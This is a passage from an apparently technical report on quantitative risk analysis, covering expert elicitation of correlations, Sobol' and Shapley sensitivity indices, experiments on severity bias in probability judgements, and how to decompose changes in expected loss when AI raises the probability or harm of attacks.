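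There are seldom enough data to estimate the correlations precisely. The 20 years of bond data gave a correlation of −0.72 between default and recovery rates. If the years were independent and the rates roughly normal, a 95 percent interval would run from about −0.41 to −0.88. Choosing between a Gaussian and a t copula is harder, because the choice depends on the extremes, and 20 years contain only one year in the worst 5 percent. There are no data for attacks that have never happened.

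### Asking experts about dependence

When data are missing, analysts usually ask experts. In *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (2017), Christoph Werner and colleagues reviewed research on how to do this. They found extensive guidance on asking experts about one uncertain quantity, but very little on asking how several are related. A question that experts find easy to answer may not supply the number the model needs.

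Instead of asking for a correlation directly, an analyst can ask, "If the chance of success turned out to be above your median estimate, how likely is it that the damage would also be above your median?" An answer of 50 percent means no relationship. For a Gaussian copula with correlation r, the answer equals 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, so 60 percent corresponds to a correlation of 0.31, two thirds to 0.5 and 75 percent to 0.71.

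Few people can reliably tell a 60 percent chance from a 75 percent one, but the two answers can imply very different expected losses. If the logarithms of the probability and the consequence each have a standard deviation of 1.5, the expected loss is twice what it would be under independence for an answer of 60 percent, and almost five times for an answer of 75 percent.

In experiments published in 2000, Robert Clemen, Gregory Fischer and Robert Winkler compared six ways of asking people about dependence. Asking people directly for the correlation gave the most accurate answers, and they found it easier than the other methods. Practice and training also helped somewhat.

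An analyst who trusts none of these answers can run the model with several values of the correlation and see whether the decision changes, or use the bounds from the previous section. Either approach may be enough for one important pair, such as the probability of an attack and its harm. But testing every combination of three values for each of 45 correlations would take 3⁴⁵ runs, more than a billion trillion.

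### Finding the inputs that matter most

Analysts often want to know which uncertain input accounts for most of the uncertainty in the result, so that they can study it further. The standard measures are Sobol' indices. The first-order index of an input is the share of the result's variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned that input's true value. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew all the other inputs.

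With independent inputs, these indices divide up the variance. The first-order indices add up to at most 100 percent, and the rest comes from interactions between inputs. With correlated inputs, the indices no longer divide the variance this way.

The product P × C is a simple example because its logarithm is ln P + ln C. If ln P and ln C have equal variances and correlation r, each has a first-order index of (1 + r)/2 and a total index of (1 − r)/2.

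| Correlation | First-order index of each input | Total index of each input | Shapley effect of each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| −0.8 | 10% | 90% | 50% |

At a correlation of 0.8, the first-order indices for P and C are 90 percent each and add up to 180 percent, because learning P also reveals most of what the analyst would learn from C. Each index still correctly describes the value of studying that input alone. But an analyst who read P's index as its share of the uncertainty would conclude that C hardly matters, and could make the same mistake about P by reading C's index that way.

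Shapley effects always add up to 100 percent. They use a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. When the inputs are learned one at a time, each is credited with the variance that learning it removes. An input's Shapley effect is its average credit over every possible order. At a correlation of 0.8, learning P first removes 90 percent of the variance and learning C then removes the other 10 percent. Reversing the order swaps the credits, so each input averages 50 percent.

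Art Owen proposed this use of the rule in *Sobol' Indices and Shapley Value* (2014) and showed that, for independent inputs, the Shapley effect lies between the first-order and total indices. Eunhye Song, Barry Nelson and Jeremy Staum extended the method to dependent inputs in *Shapley Effects for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2016).

A Shapley effect can attribute part of the variance in a result to an input that does not affect it. Suppose a model includes an attacker's skill and budget, which are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, and the loss is proportional to skill alone. The budget's Shapley effect is then 32 percent of the variance in the loss. That is reasonable if the analyst is deciding what to investigate, because learning the budget would reveal something about the skill. It would mislead someone deciding what to change, because cutting the budget would not change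 the loss in this model.

Shapley effects also take more computing. Ten inputs can be learned in 3.6 million orders, so Song, Nelson and Staum use a random sample of those orders. At each step, the analyst needs the distribution of the remaining inputs given those already learned, which can be calculated only from a full joint distribution. A wrong correlation or copula can therefore change both the estimated loss and which inputs appear most important.

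## Do judgements of severity distort judgements of probability?

Many risk models take both the probability and the consequence from people's judgements. These judgements can be correlated even if the actual probability and consequence are not. If experts think an attack is more likely because it would be deadlier, a model that multiplies their two estimates counts the severity twice.

Ordinary ratings cannot show whether judgements of severity distort judgements of probability, because severe events tend to be rarer than mild ones and an expert who gives them low probabilities may be right. A test needs an event whose probability everyone can see and whose severity the experimenters can change.

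### Poisonous apples and sour apples

In *Estimating the probability of negative events*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) showed people grids of 2,236 coloured cells that represented the trees in an orchard. One colour marked the trees with bad fruit. Some people read that this fruit was fatally poisonous, and others read that it was only sour. Everyone then estimated the chance that the farmer's daughter would pick bad fruit if she chose at random. Both groups saw the same grids, so the right answers were the same.

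| Experiment | People analysed | Share of trees with bad fruit | Variation between people explained by severity | Average increase when the fruit was poisonous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 73 | Under 5%, 50%, over 90% | 9% | About 5 percentage points |
| Exact repeat | 100 | The same | 4% | About 3 points |
| New colours and grids | 227 | About 20%, 50%, 80% | 2% | About 3 points |

The last column follows from the test statistics. All three differences were statistically significant, the second and third only narrowly.

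The increase did not differ significantly between the three grids in any experiment. An increase of a few percentage points hardly matters when the probability is 50 percent, but it matters more for rare events. When fewer than 5 percent of the trees had bad fruit, people who read about sour apples gave an average estimate of 13 percent, so an extra 3 points would raise their estimate by about a quarter. Their estimate was already more than 8 points too high, which is a larger error than the one severity caused. The experiments cannot show how severity affects estimates of a probability such as 1 in 10,000, because the answer scale in the first two went up in steps of 5 percentage points.

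### The cost of guessing too low

Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, had already proposed an explanation: when errors in one direction do more harm, people shift their estimates in the other direction. For example, a patient who hears of a "slight chance" of skin cancer may skip check-ups and die if they take it to mean too low a number, but will have only a few unnecessary check-ups if they take it to mean too high a number.

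The size of the shift depends on how uncertain the person is. If guessing too low is k times as bad as guessing too high by the same amount, the estimate with the lowest expected loss is the one the person thinks has a k/(k + 1) chance of being at or above the true value. Suppose an expert's median estimate is 1 in 1,000, with a lognormal spread of s = 1.5, and k is 4. The best estimate is then the 80th percentile, or about 3.5 in 1,000. With s = 0.2, it is about 1.2 in 1,000. This kind of bias would therefore be largest for the events that experts know least about.

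Weber's account predicts no bias when overestimating and underestimating the probability are equally harmful, as they are if nobody will act on the estimate. Harris, Corner and Hahn tested this with 192 people who all read about poisonous apples. Some read that the farmer could do nothing more to protect his daughter. Others read that he was considering an electric fence and wanted the estimate to help him decide. The second group's estimates were about 3 points higher on average.

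In their last experiment, 205 people judged where debris from air force training flights would land. Severity raised the estimates when the air force wanted the estimates to help assess a possible site, but not when it had no other site to use. This fits Weber's account, although the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. Harris also ran two experiments, not included in the 2009 paper, in which a plane had to drop a bomb. People gave similar probabilities whether the bomb might hit a city or empty fields.

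### Later experiments

*Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) mainly tested whether people think bad events are less likely to happen to themselves than to others. It found no evidence of this, but three of its experiments also varied severity. In the first of these, 389 Americans estimated probabilities for dice throws and for where a falling container would land, and they gave higher estimates when the outcome was harmful.

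The second was a game in which a player draws four times from a bag of six counters, one of them red, putting the counter back each time. The 200 participants estimated the chance of drawing red at least once. Their average estimate was 46 percent if drawing red would cost the player £5, and 37 percent if nothing was at stake. The true chance is 52 percent, so the people who considered a loss were more accurate. A bias towards higher numbers can improve an estimate that would otherwise be too low.

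The third experiment repeated the game with 189 people and clearer instructions, and severity had no overall effect. Harris and colleagues thought chance could explain the difference between the two results. The positive results also fit poorly with Weber's account, because no decision depended on anyone's estimate of where a counter or container would end up.

Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, offered another explanation, that people mistake their own arousal about an outcome for a sign that it is likely. De Molière and Harris (2016), in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, could not reproduce the earlier results, and their combined analysis favoured no effect. The 2017 paper describes this as a failure to replicate for positive outcomes, so it is weaker evidence about harmful ones.

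Severity probably raises probability estimates by a few percentage points in some settings, but researchers have not settled why. The participants were students and members of the public rather than risk analysts. A different bias can arise when analysts make estimates after an accident. In ten experiments with 2,043 people, Kneer and Skoczeń found that people who knew harm had occurred judged it to have been more probable beforehand.

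### Do experts multiply?

Some assessments ask experts for a single overall rating of risk. *An empirical test of the perceived relationship between risk and the constituents* (Sommestad, Karlzén and colleagues, 2016) tested whether such ratings behave like probability times severity. Ten researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, five of them information security specialists, rated 105 possible incidents, such as the theft of a memory stick holding five years of a scientist's work. They marked each incident's probability over the next ten years on a line from 0 to 100 percent and its severity on one from 0 to 10, where 5 meant half as harmful as 10.

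One to two weeks later, they rated the risk of each incident by marking how high a priority eliminating the incident would be if it cost nothing, and by writing down how much they would pay to insure against it.

A weighted sum of severity and probability, with the best weights for each person, explained just over half of the variation in priorities and 38 percent of the variation in insurance prices. Including their product added only 1.5 and 2.4 percentage points on average. The product made a significant difference for three of the ten people on priorities and for two on insurance. Severity mattered to all ten when they set priorities, but probability mattered to only four. The security specialists were no more inclined to multiply severity by probability than the others were.

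Neil Weinstein had found the opposite in 2000, when 12 people rated 201 health risks. In his study, the product alone explained about 90 percent of what the fuller model could. Sommestad and colleagues considered several explanations for the difference, including that illnesses are more familiar than security incidents, but could not tell which was right.

The wording of the question may also matter. In *Consequences of perceived risk*, Sjöberg reported that people's ratings of risk mostly followed probability, while their demand for reducing it mostly followed severity. Priorities and insurance prices are closer to demand than to ratings of risk. *Are trivial risks the greatest risks of all?* disputes this finding, arguing that Sjöberg asked about trivial outcomes such as catching a cold, which led people to take "risk" to mean probability.

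Either way, an overall rating is a poor substitute for the product of probability and severity. Sommestad and colleagues recommend asking for the two separately and then multiplying them. This combines the estimates correctly, but the same person still gives both, so their judgement of severity can still influence their judgement of probability.

### Separate experts and fixed definitions

An analyst could ask one group of experts for the probability and another for the consequence. The first group should know as little as possible about the harm, like the people who read about sour apples. This is hard to arrange outside a laboratory, since a biologist who estimates the chance that someone releases a pathogen knows what the pathogen does.

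Separating the groups can also remove real dependence. For the dam with the uninspected foundation, experts who did not assume a breach would estimate the damage at $55 million instead of $92 million. The second group therefore has to know exactly which event the first group is judging and assume that it has happened.

A fixed definition of the event, with a threshold and a period, helps with this and also stops experts from imagining a rarer event when the question sounds more serious. But it does not remove the effect of severity, which appeared in the orchard experiments even though the event was completely clear.

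Going further and dividing the event into the ways it could happen may introduce a new bias. People judge an outcome less likely when they see the probability of each path to it. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, found that a small group who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of this effect. (A later section covers the dispute over whether to ask experts narrow questions or ask directly about the final outcome.)

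### Probabilities across severity levels

An analyst can also ask an expert how likely each level of harm is. Suppose the expert gives a 70 percent chance of no loss, 20 percent of $1 million, 7 percent of $10 million, 2 percent of $100 million and 1 percent of $1 billion. The expected loss is then $12.9 million. If the analyst had asked only for the chance of a loss and its typical size, the expert might have said 30 percent and $1 million, which gives an expected loss of $0.3 million. Asking about each level also means the analyst doesn't need a separate judgement of how probability and consequence are correlated.

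*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that used this approach. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see each other's reasons and can revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 AI risks, each rating the risks within their expertise. They gave probabilities for five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses).

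The experts considered two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

| Risk | Average severity, business as usual (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
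| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

The three risks have the same average severity but different chances of catastrophe, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. An analyst also could not use an average on this scale as the consequence to multiply by a probability, because averaging treats the step from level 4 to level 5 as no larger than the step from level 1 to level 2.

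The answers also suggest that mitigation would change the kind of harm as well as its probability. For dangerous capabilities, the chance of catastrophe fell by 44 percent. If the chance of every other harmful level had fallen by the same proportion, average severity would have dropped by about 1.1 points, but it dropped by no more than 0.53 for any of the 24 risks. The experts must have expected a different mix of harms, most likely with milder ones replacing some catastrophes. An analyst who held the conditional consequence fixed would miss this change, and giving each scenario a single probability and a single severity might not reveal it.

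This method also has limits. Its top level has no upper bound, so it does not distinguish a million deaths from a billion. In the invented example, the top level has a probability of 1 percent but accounts for 78 percent of the expected loss, so a small error there affects the result more than a large one elsewhere. Experts could still give the worst level a higher probability because it is so severe. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and note that levels may not be equivalent across types of harm. "Authoritarian lock-in", for example, might be far worse than a million deaths.

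### What happens to a comparison

A biased probability estimate does not always bias a comparison between two scenarios. Suppose the true probability of an attack is 2 percent in the baseline scenario and 4 percent in the modified one.

| Bias in the experts' answers | Baseline | Modified | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% | 2 | 2 points |
| Both multiplied by 1.5 | 3% | 6% | 2 | 3 points |
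| Baseline multiplied by 1.5, modified by 2 | 3% | 8% | 2.7 | 5 points |
| Both raised by 3 points | 5% | 7% | 1.4 | 2 points |

A bias cancels in the ratio of the two answers only if it multiplies both by the same factor. If it adds the same amount to both, it cancels in the difference but pulls the ratio towards 1. The orchard results looked more like an added amount. The pattern may be different for rare events, because an expert judging a 1 in 10,000 event is unlikely to add 3 percentage points.

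When an analyst uses only one scenario, any bias that judgements of severity introduce into the probability estimates does not cancel out. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compares the AI risks that large companies acknowledge with the Delphi experts' business-as-usual estimates. If judgements of severity inflated those estimates more for some risks than for others, they would distort the comparison.

Comparing the two Delphi scenarios would remove a shared bias, but other differences would remain. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations briefly and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. They also could not tell whether the largest risks fell the most because they are easier to reduce or because they started higher.

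Severity is most likely to bias both estimates equally if both questions describe the same harm, such as an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. But the bias may differ even then. In the electric fence experiment, the apples were equally poisonous for everyone, yet estimates were higher when a decision depended on the estimate. An expert who believes that new regulation depends on the estimate for the scenario with AI, and that nothing depends on the baseline estimate, has a reason to raise only the first. Analysts can reduce this risk by asking the same experts about both scenarios and stating the same purpose for both questions.

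## Under what conditions does holding one component fixed give the right comparison?

An analyst can sometimes correctly compare a baseline scenario with a modified one without knowing how much harm either would do. Whether this is possible depends on how the change affects the conditional consequence and whether the decision requires a ratio or an amount.

### Splitting a change in risk

Let ΔP be the change in probability, P₁ − P₀, and let ΔC be the change in the conditional consequence, C₁ − C₀. Replacing P₁ with P₀ + ΔP and C₁ with C₀ + ΔC and multiplying out the brackets gives

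P₁C₁ − P₀C₀ = C₀ΔP + P₀ΔC + ΔPΔC.

Suppose AI raises the yearly chance of a successful attack from 2 to 4 percent and the average damage from $100 million to $150 million. The expected yearly loss rises by $4 million, from $2 million to $6 million. The higher probability alone would have added $2 million, and the greater damage alone would have added $1 million. The remaining $1 million arises only because both increased.

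An analyst who holds the damage fixed at $100 million counts only C₀ΔP, which is $2 million. This omits P₀ΔC + ΔPΔC, which equals P₁ΔC, where P₁ is the probability in the modified scenario. A given rise in damage therefore causes a larger error when AI also makes the attack much more likely.

The joint term, ΔPΔC, belongs to neither cause alone. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) compares such a term to a cup of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. Someone who had to credit the coffee to one of them could only credit whichever went into the cup last. There are several ways to divide the $4 million:

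| Method | Due to probability | Due to damage | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the joint term separate | $2m | $1m | $1m |
| Change the probability first, then the damage | $2m | $2m | |
| Change the damage first, then the probability | $3m | $1m | |
| Average the two orders | $2.5m | $1.5m | |

The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published both the averaging method and the one with a separate joint term in 1955 (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025, *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*). Demographers had wanted to know how much of the gap between two populations' death rates came from differences in age and how much from different death rates at the same age.

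When the change in expected loss is expressed as a ratio, there is no joint effect to divide between probability and damage. The expected loss tripled because the probability doubled and the damage rose by half, and 2 × 1.5 = 3 whichever change is applied first. The same is true with more factors. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected harm from a type of AI-assisted attack as the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success. If AI doubles both the attempts and the chance of success, the expected harm becomes four times as large. Expressed as a difference, this is a 300 percent increase, of which 100 points come from the attempts alone, 100 from the chance of success alone and 100 from the two together.

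### When an unknown consequence cancels

If the conditional consequence is the same in both scenarios, it cancels and the risk ratio is P₁/P₀, so the analyst doesn't need to know the consequence. If the estimate of the consequence is too low by a factor of 1,000, both expected losses are too low by the same factor and their ratio is still right.

The ratio can also be right when the baseline probability and the consequence are both uncertain and correlated with each other. Let U be the uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the probability. The risk ratio is then

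E[U × P₀ × C] / E[P₀ × C].

If U is independent of the pair (P₀, C), the numerator equals E[U] × E[P₀ × C]. The risk ratio is therefore E[U], however strongly P₀ and C are correlated.

Suppose the operator of the dam with the uninspected foundation raises the water level, which doubles the chance of a breach whether the foundation is sound or weak. The expected loss doubles from $5.05 million to $10.1 million. The engineer who multiplied separate best estimates would get about $3 million before the change and $6 million after it. Both figures are too low, but their ratio of two is correct.

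The engineer would get the wrong ratio if the higher water tripled the chance of a breach for a weak foundation and had no effect on a sound one. The average uplift over the two equally likely cases would still be 2, but the expected loss would rise to $15.05 million, almost three times its original level. This is because the uplift now depends on the foundation, which also determines the baseline probability and the damage.

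It is not enough for the uplift to be unrelated to the baseline probability and to the damage separately. In the next example, four cases are equally likely:

| Baseline chance | Damage | Uplift | Baseline expected loss | Modified expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1m | 3 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| 1% | $3m | 1 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| 3% | $1m | 1 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| 3% | $3m | 3 | $90,000 | $270,000 |
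| Average | | 2 | $40,000 | $90,000 |

Uplifts of 1 and 3 remain equally likely if we learn only the baseline chance or only the damage. But the risk ratio is 2.25 instead of 2, because the uplift is 3 in the case that already has the greatest expected loss.

### Weighting the uplift by harm

When AI helps some groups more than others, the risk ratio is a weighted average of their uplifts. If group k has a baseline expected harm of Hₖ and AI multiplies it by Uₖ, the total rises from the sum of Hₖ to the sum of UₖHₖ. Dividing the second sum by the first gives

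risk ratio = Σ wₖUₖ,

where wₖ is group k's share of the baseline harm.

This formula comes from medical statistics. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki, 2016) gives a short proof for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient has a side effect. In that example, the weight for men is their share of the patients who would have had the side effect without the drug, rather than their share of all patients. Huitfeldt and colleagues trace equivalent weights to a 1972 paper by Olli Miettinen. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to outcomes that vary in size, such as harm measured in deaths or dollars.

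The weights matter a great deal for the two groups of attackers in the first section. Group A makes 100 attempts, each with a 0.1 chance of success, and does 1 unit of harm per success. Group B makes one attempt with a 0.5 chance of success and would do 1,000 units of harm if it succeeded.

| | Expected successes | Expected harm | Harm per success | Ratio of successes | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
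| Baseline | 10.5 | 510 | 48.6 | | |
| AI doubles Group A's chance of success | 20.5 | 520 | 25.4 | 1.95 | 1.02 |
| AI doubles Group B's chance of success | 11 | 1,010 | 91.8 | 1.05 | 1.98 |
| AI doubles both | 21 | 1,020 | 48.6 | 2 | 2 |

Group A accounts for 95 percent of baseline successes but only 2 percent of baseline harm, so its uplift barely affects the risk ratio. If AI helps only Group A, successes rise by 95 percent but harm rises by only 2 percent. If it helps only Group B, successes rise by 5 percent and harm by 98 percent.

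Holding the harm per success at 1 for Group A and 1,000 for Group B gives the right expected harm in every row. Holding the pooled average at 48.6 instead gives 996 units of harm when AI helps Group A, almost twice the true figure, and 534 when it helps Group B, about half the true figure. The pooled average can be held fixed only when AI helps both groups equally. Huitfeldt and colleagues similarly note that if a drug's risk ratio is the same in every group, any set of weights gives the right answer.

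The size of the error follows from the covariance formula in an earlier section. If AI changes how often each group succeeds but not how much harm each success does, then

C₁ / C₀ = 1 + correlation × CV(U) × CV(C),

where the correlation and the coefficients of variation describe the successes in the baseline scenario. Suppose the uplift has a CV of 0.2 and the harm has a CV of 0.5. The change in the mix of attackers can then move the average harm by at most 10 percent. In the two-group example, the harm has a CV of 4.4 across baseline successes. Helping only Group A gives the uplift a CV of just 0.11, yet this cuts the average harm almost in half.

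The formula also shows how finely an analyst has to divide the attackers. Dividing a group further changes the answer only if its members differ in both the uplift they get and the harm they do per success.

Weighting cannot handle a group that had no chance of success before, because the group has no share of the baseline harm and its uplift is infinite. Colnet and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that every group has some baseline risk. When the case does arise, the analyst has to add the new group's harm separately. Suppose AI enables a Group C to make 10 attempts, each with a 0.1 chance of doing 200 units of harm. Expected successes rise by only about 10 percent, from 10.5 to 11.5, but expected harm rises by 39 percent, from 510 to 710.

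### Finding out why the average harm changed

If the average harm per success differs between two scenarios, either the attacks have become more or less harmful or their mix has changed. An analyst who has figures for each group can separate these explanations with Kitagawa's method. When AI helps only Group A, the harm per success within each group stays the same, so the change in mix accounts for the whole fall in the average from 48.6 to 25.4.

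The answer is less clear when the harm within groups changes too. Suppose half of the successful attacks in the baseline scenario are phishing, which costs victims $10,000 on average, and half are ransomware, which costs them $20,000. With AI, ransomware's share rises to 70 percent and the average phishing loss rises to $30,000, while the average ransomware loss stays the same. The average loss per successful attack rises from $15,000 to $23,000.

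| Losses used to value the change in mix | Due to the mix | Due to losses within each type |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +$2,000 | +$6,000 |
| Modified | −$2,000 | +$10,000 |
| Average of the two | $0 | +$8,000 |

The shift towards ransomware raises the average loss when losses are held at baseline, because ransomware costs more than phishing at baseline. It lowers the average when losses are held at their modified values, because phishing then costs more than ransomware. Kitagawa's method averages these two effects to zero, which hides their opposite signs.

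Economists call this the index number problem. It arises in the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which uses regressions to explain a gap between two groups, such as the difference between men's and women's wages. Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published the method separately in 1973. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that Kitagawa's method is the special case of this decomposition with yes-or-no outcomes, characteristics that fall into categories, and linear regression.

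Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, tested how often the choice of reference group reverses a conclusion. They compared deaths among men and women in 139 subsets of a dataset on intensive care patients. With linear regression, at least one component changed sign in 27 subsets, but only two of these reversals were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. With TabPFN, a pretrained AI model that makes predictions from tables of data, this happened in 76 subsets, and 19 of the reversals were significant.

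In one subset, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. Differences in the patients' condition on admission appeared to add 2.1 points to this gap when women were the reference group. With men as the reference group, they appeared to reduce it by 0.7 points, although that estimate was not significantly different from zero. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both results.

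A decomposition of this kind is arithmetic, and its parts need not be causal effects. *Decomposing mental health inequities* contrasts it with mediation analysis, which assumes that the exposure affects an intermediate step, which then affects the outcome. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) discusses when an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition can also be interpreted causally, as the effect of an intervention that changes the explanatory characteristics.

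In a risk model, access to AI is the exposure, a successful attack is the intermediate step and harm is the outcome. One form of mediation analysis divides the total effect of an exposure into four parts. The first is the effect the exposure would have without the intermediate step, which is zero if failed attacks do no harm. The other three are the terms of the risk decomposition:

| Term | Name in mediation analysis | Meaning in the risk model |
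|---|---|---|
| C₀ΔP | Pure indirect effect | AI makes success more likely, at the baseline harm |
| P₀ΔC | Reference interaction | AI adds harm to attacks that would have succeeded anyway |
| ΔPΔC | Mediated interaction | AI adds harm to the additional successes |

The fixed-consequence assumption therefore means that AI affects harm only by making success more likely. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie of how badly such an assumption can fail. A drug activates proteins in the body and then works with them to attack a disease. Neither the drug nor the proteins have any effect alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero although the treatment works. Similarly, if an attacker needed AI both to break into a system and to do any damage there, the whole increase in risk would come from the term ΔPΔC. An analyst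 who held the damage at its baseline level of zero would find no increase.

Interpreting these terms causally requires assumptions beyond the arithmetic. If skilled attackers succeed more often and also do more harm, the average harm of successful attacks can change even if AI doesn't change the harm of any particular attack. In the two-group example, helping Group A makes ΔC negative, as if AI had made attacks milder. Analysing the groups separately solves this problem if skill is the only factor that affects both success and harm, and AI doesn't change it. If AI also makes the attackers more skilled, separating the terms requires stronger assumptions.

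### The conditions

An analyst can hold the consequence fixed and still get the right comparison if four conditions hold:

- **Same event.** The probabilities in both scenarios refer to the same event, with the same severity cut-off and the same unit, such as per attempt or per year.
- **No effect on harm.** The change does not affect how much harm a given actor does on average by successfully attacking a given target.
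- **No composition change.** The mix of actors, targets and types of event among the successes stays the same, or the analyst models the groups separately and holds the harm fixed within each one.
- **A relative decision.** The decision depends on a ratio or a ranking rather than on the size of the risk.

Violations can cancel each other out. If AI makes every attack 50 percent more harmful, but a shift towards less ambitious attackers lowers the average harm per attack by a third, the conditional consequence stays the same. An analyst would need evidence about both changes to rely on them cancelling out.

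How the event is defined can determine whether a change affects the conditional consequence. Suppose the harm from successful attacks has a power-law tail with α = 2, and AI doubles the harm from every attack without making attacks more likely to succeed. If the event is "a successful attack", its probability stays the same and the average harm doubles, so a comparison that holds average harm fixed would miss the entire increase in risk.

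If the event is instead "an attack that does at least $10 million of damage", its probability quadruples, because attacks that would have done between $5 million and $10 million now pass the cut-off. The average damage above the cut-off stays at $20 million, by the formula in the second section. Holding that average fixed gives the right risk ratio of 4 for large attacks. This result depends on the power law, because the average above the cut-off would generally change with another distribution.

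A ranking of options for the same scenario can remain correct under some changes in harm. Suppose one safeguard would leave a 1 percent chance of a successful attack and another would leave 2 percent. Even if AI has made attacks more harmful by an unknown factor, the first safeguard is better as long as that factor is the same for both. Ranking different kinds of attack by uplift is much less reliable. Doubling the probability of an attack with a baseline expected loss of $1 million adds $1 million to the expected loss, while a 10 percent increase in the probability of an attack with a baseline of $100 million adds $10 million.

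### How far would the consequence have to fall?

An analyst often suspects that the conditional consequence will change but cannot say by how much. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) recommends break-even analysis for a similar problem in regulation. An agency works out how large a rule's benefits would have to be to equal its costs, and what would have to happen for the rule to achieve them. The US Food and Drug Administration used this method for a 2015 food safety rule. It could not predict precisely how often rare contamination would occur, so it asked how effective the rule would need to be to justify its cost.

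Two scenarios have equal risk when the risk ratio is 1. The risk rises if C₁/C₀ is greater than P₀/P₁. If the probability doubles, the risk rises unless the conditional consequence falls by at least half.

| AI multiplies the probability by | The risk still rises unless the conditional consequence falls by more than |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 90% |

An analyst can then ask whether such a fall is plausible. A 9 percent fall could easily result from a small shift in who attacks, so a 10 percent increase in probability is weak evidence that the risk has risen. A tenfold increase is much stronger evidence.

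Passing this test shows the direction of the change in risk but not its size. When AI helps Group A, successes rise by 95 percent, so the average harm would have to fall by 49 percent to offset the increase. It falls by 48 percent, so the risk rises by 2 percent, rather than the 95 percent we would get by holding the average harm fixed.

If the conditional consequence can only rise, P₁/P₀ is a lower bound on the risk ratio. For example, if AI doubles the probability of an attack and can only make it more harmful, the risk at least doubles. If the conditional consequence could instead be anywhere from 0.8 to 3 times its baseline value, doubling the probability gives a risk ratio between 1.6 and 6.

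This lower bound can fail for pooled figures even if AI makes every attack worse. Suppose AI doubles Group A's chance of success and makes both groups' attacks 10 percent more harmful. Expected harm rises from 510 to 572, a risk ratio of 1.12, although successes rise by a factor of 1.95. The average harm per success falls because a larger share of successes are now small. Applying the bound to each group and weighting by baseline harm gives 1.02, which is below the true ratio.

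A composition change of this kind can make the increase in risk very small, but cannot turn it into a decrease. If no group succeeds less often or does less harm per success, every uplift in the weighted average is at least 1, so the risk ratio is also at least 1. The risk can fall only if some group attacks less often, succeeds less often or does less harm per success. For example, if AI made Group A's method so easy that Group B dropped its own plan and copied it, total successes would nearly double, from 10.5 to 20.2, but the expected harm would fall from 510 to about 20.

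### Holding the probability fixed instead

Some measures, such as evacuation plans and stockpiles of medicine, limit the harm from an event without making it less likely. An analyst can compare them by holding the probability fixed. The risk ratio is then C₁/C₀, and an unknown probability cancels in the same way as an unknown consequence. This is especially useful for terrorism, where the probability of an attack is often the hardest part to estimate.

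Suppose a chemical attack on an underground railway would kill 1,000 people. A stockpile of antidotes would reduce the deaths to 400, and faster evacuation would reduce them to 700. The stockpile saves twice as many lives as the evacuation plan, whatever the probability of an attack. If the stockpile costs three times as much, the evacuation plan saves more lives per dollar, again whatever the probability.

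Whether either is worth buying does depend on the probability. If the stockpile costs $6 million a year, each life saved costs $10 million when the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, and $1 billion when the chance is 1 in 100,000.

The same conditions apply when probability is held fixed. The measure must not change the probability, but a stockpile might do so by leading attackers to choose another target. The analyst must also weight the effects by baseline harm. Halving the harm from each of Group A's attacks would reduce the total from 510 to 505, while halving it for Group B's attacks would reduce the total to 260.

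Many security measures aim to reduce the probability instead. According to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, the White House budget office had identified 69 draft, proposed and final regulations on homeland security by March 2003. Of these, 49 aimed to reduce the risk of a future attack and six aimed to limit its effects. An analyst could compare the six with one another while holding the probability fixed, provided they concerned the same kind of attack and did not deter attackers. To compare one of the six with one of the 49, the analyst would have to estimate how much the first changes the consequences and how much the second changes the probability.

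Even then, the savings in lives do not add up. Suppose the chance of the chemical attack is 1 percent a year, so the expected loss is 10 deaths a year. Guards who halve the chance of an attack would save 5 lives a year on average, and the stockpile would save 6. Both together would save 8 rather than 11, because the stockpile saves no one in the attacks that the guards prevent. The difference of 3 is the joint term, ΔPΔC. Multiplying the ratios gives the correct result, since 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which leaves 2 deaths a year.

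### Limits on absolute risk

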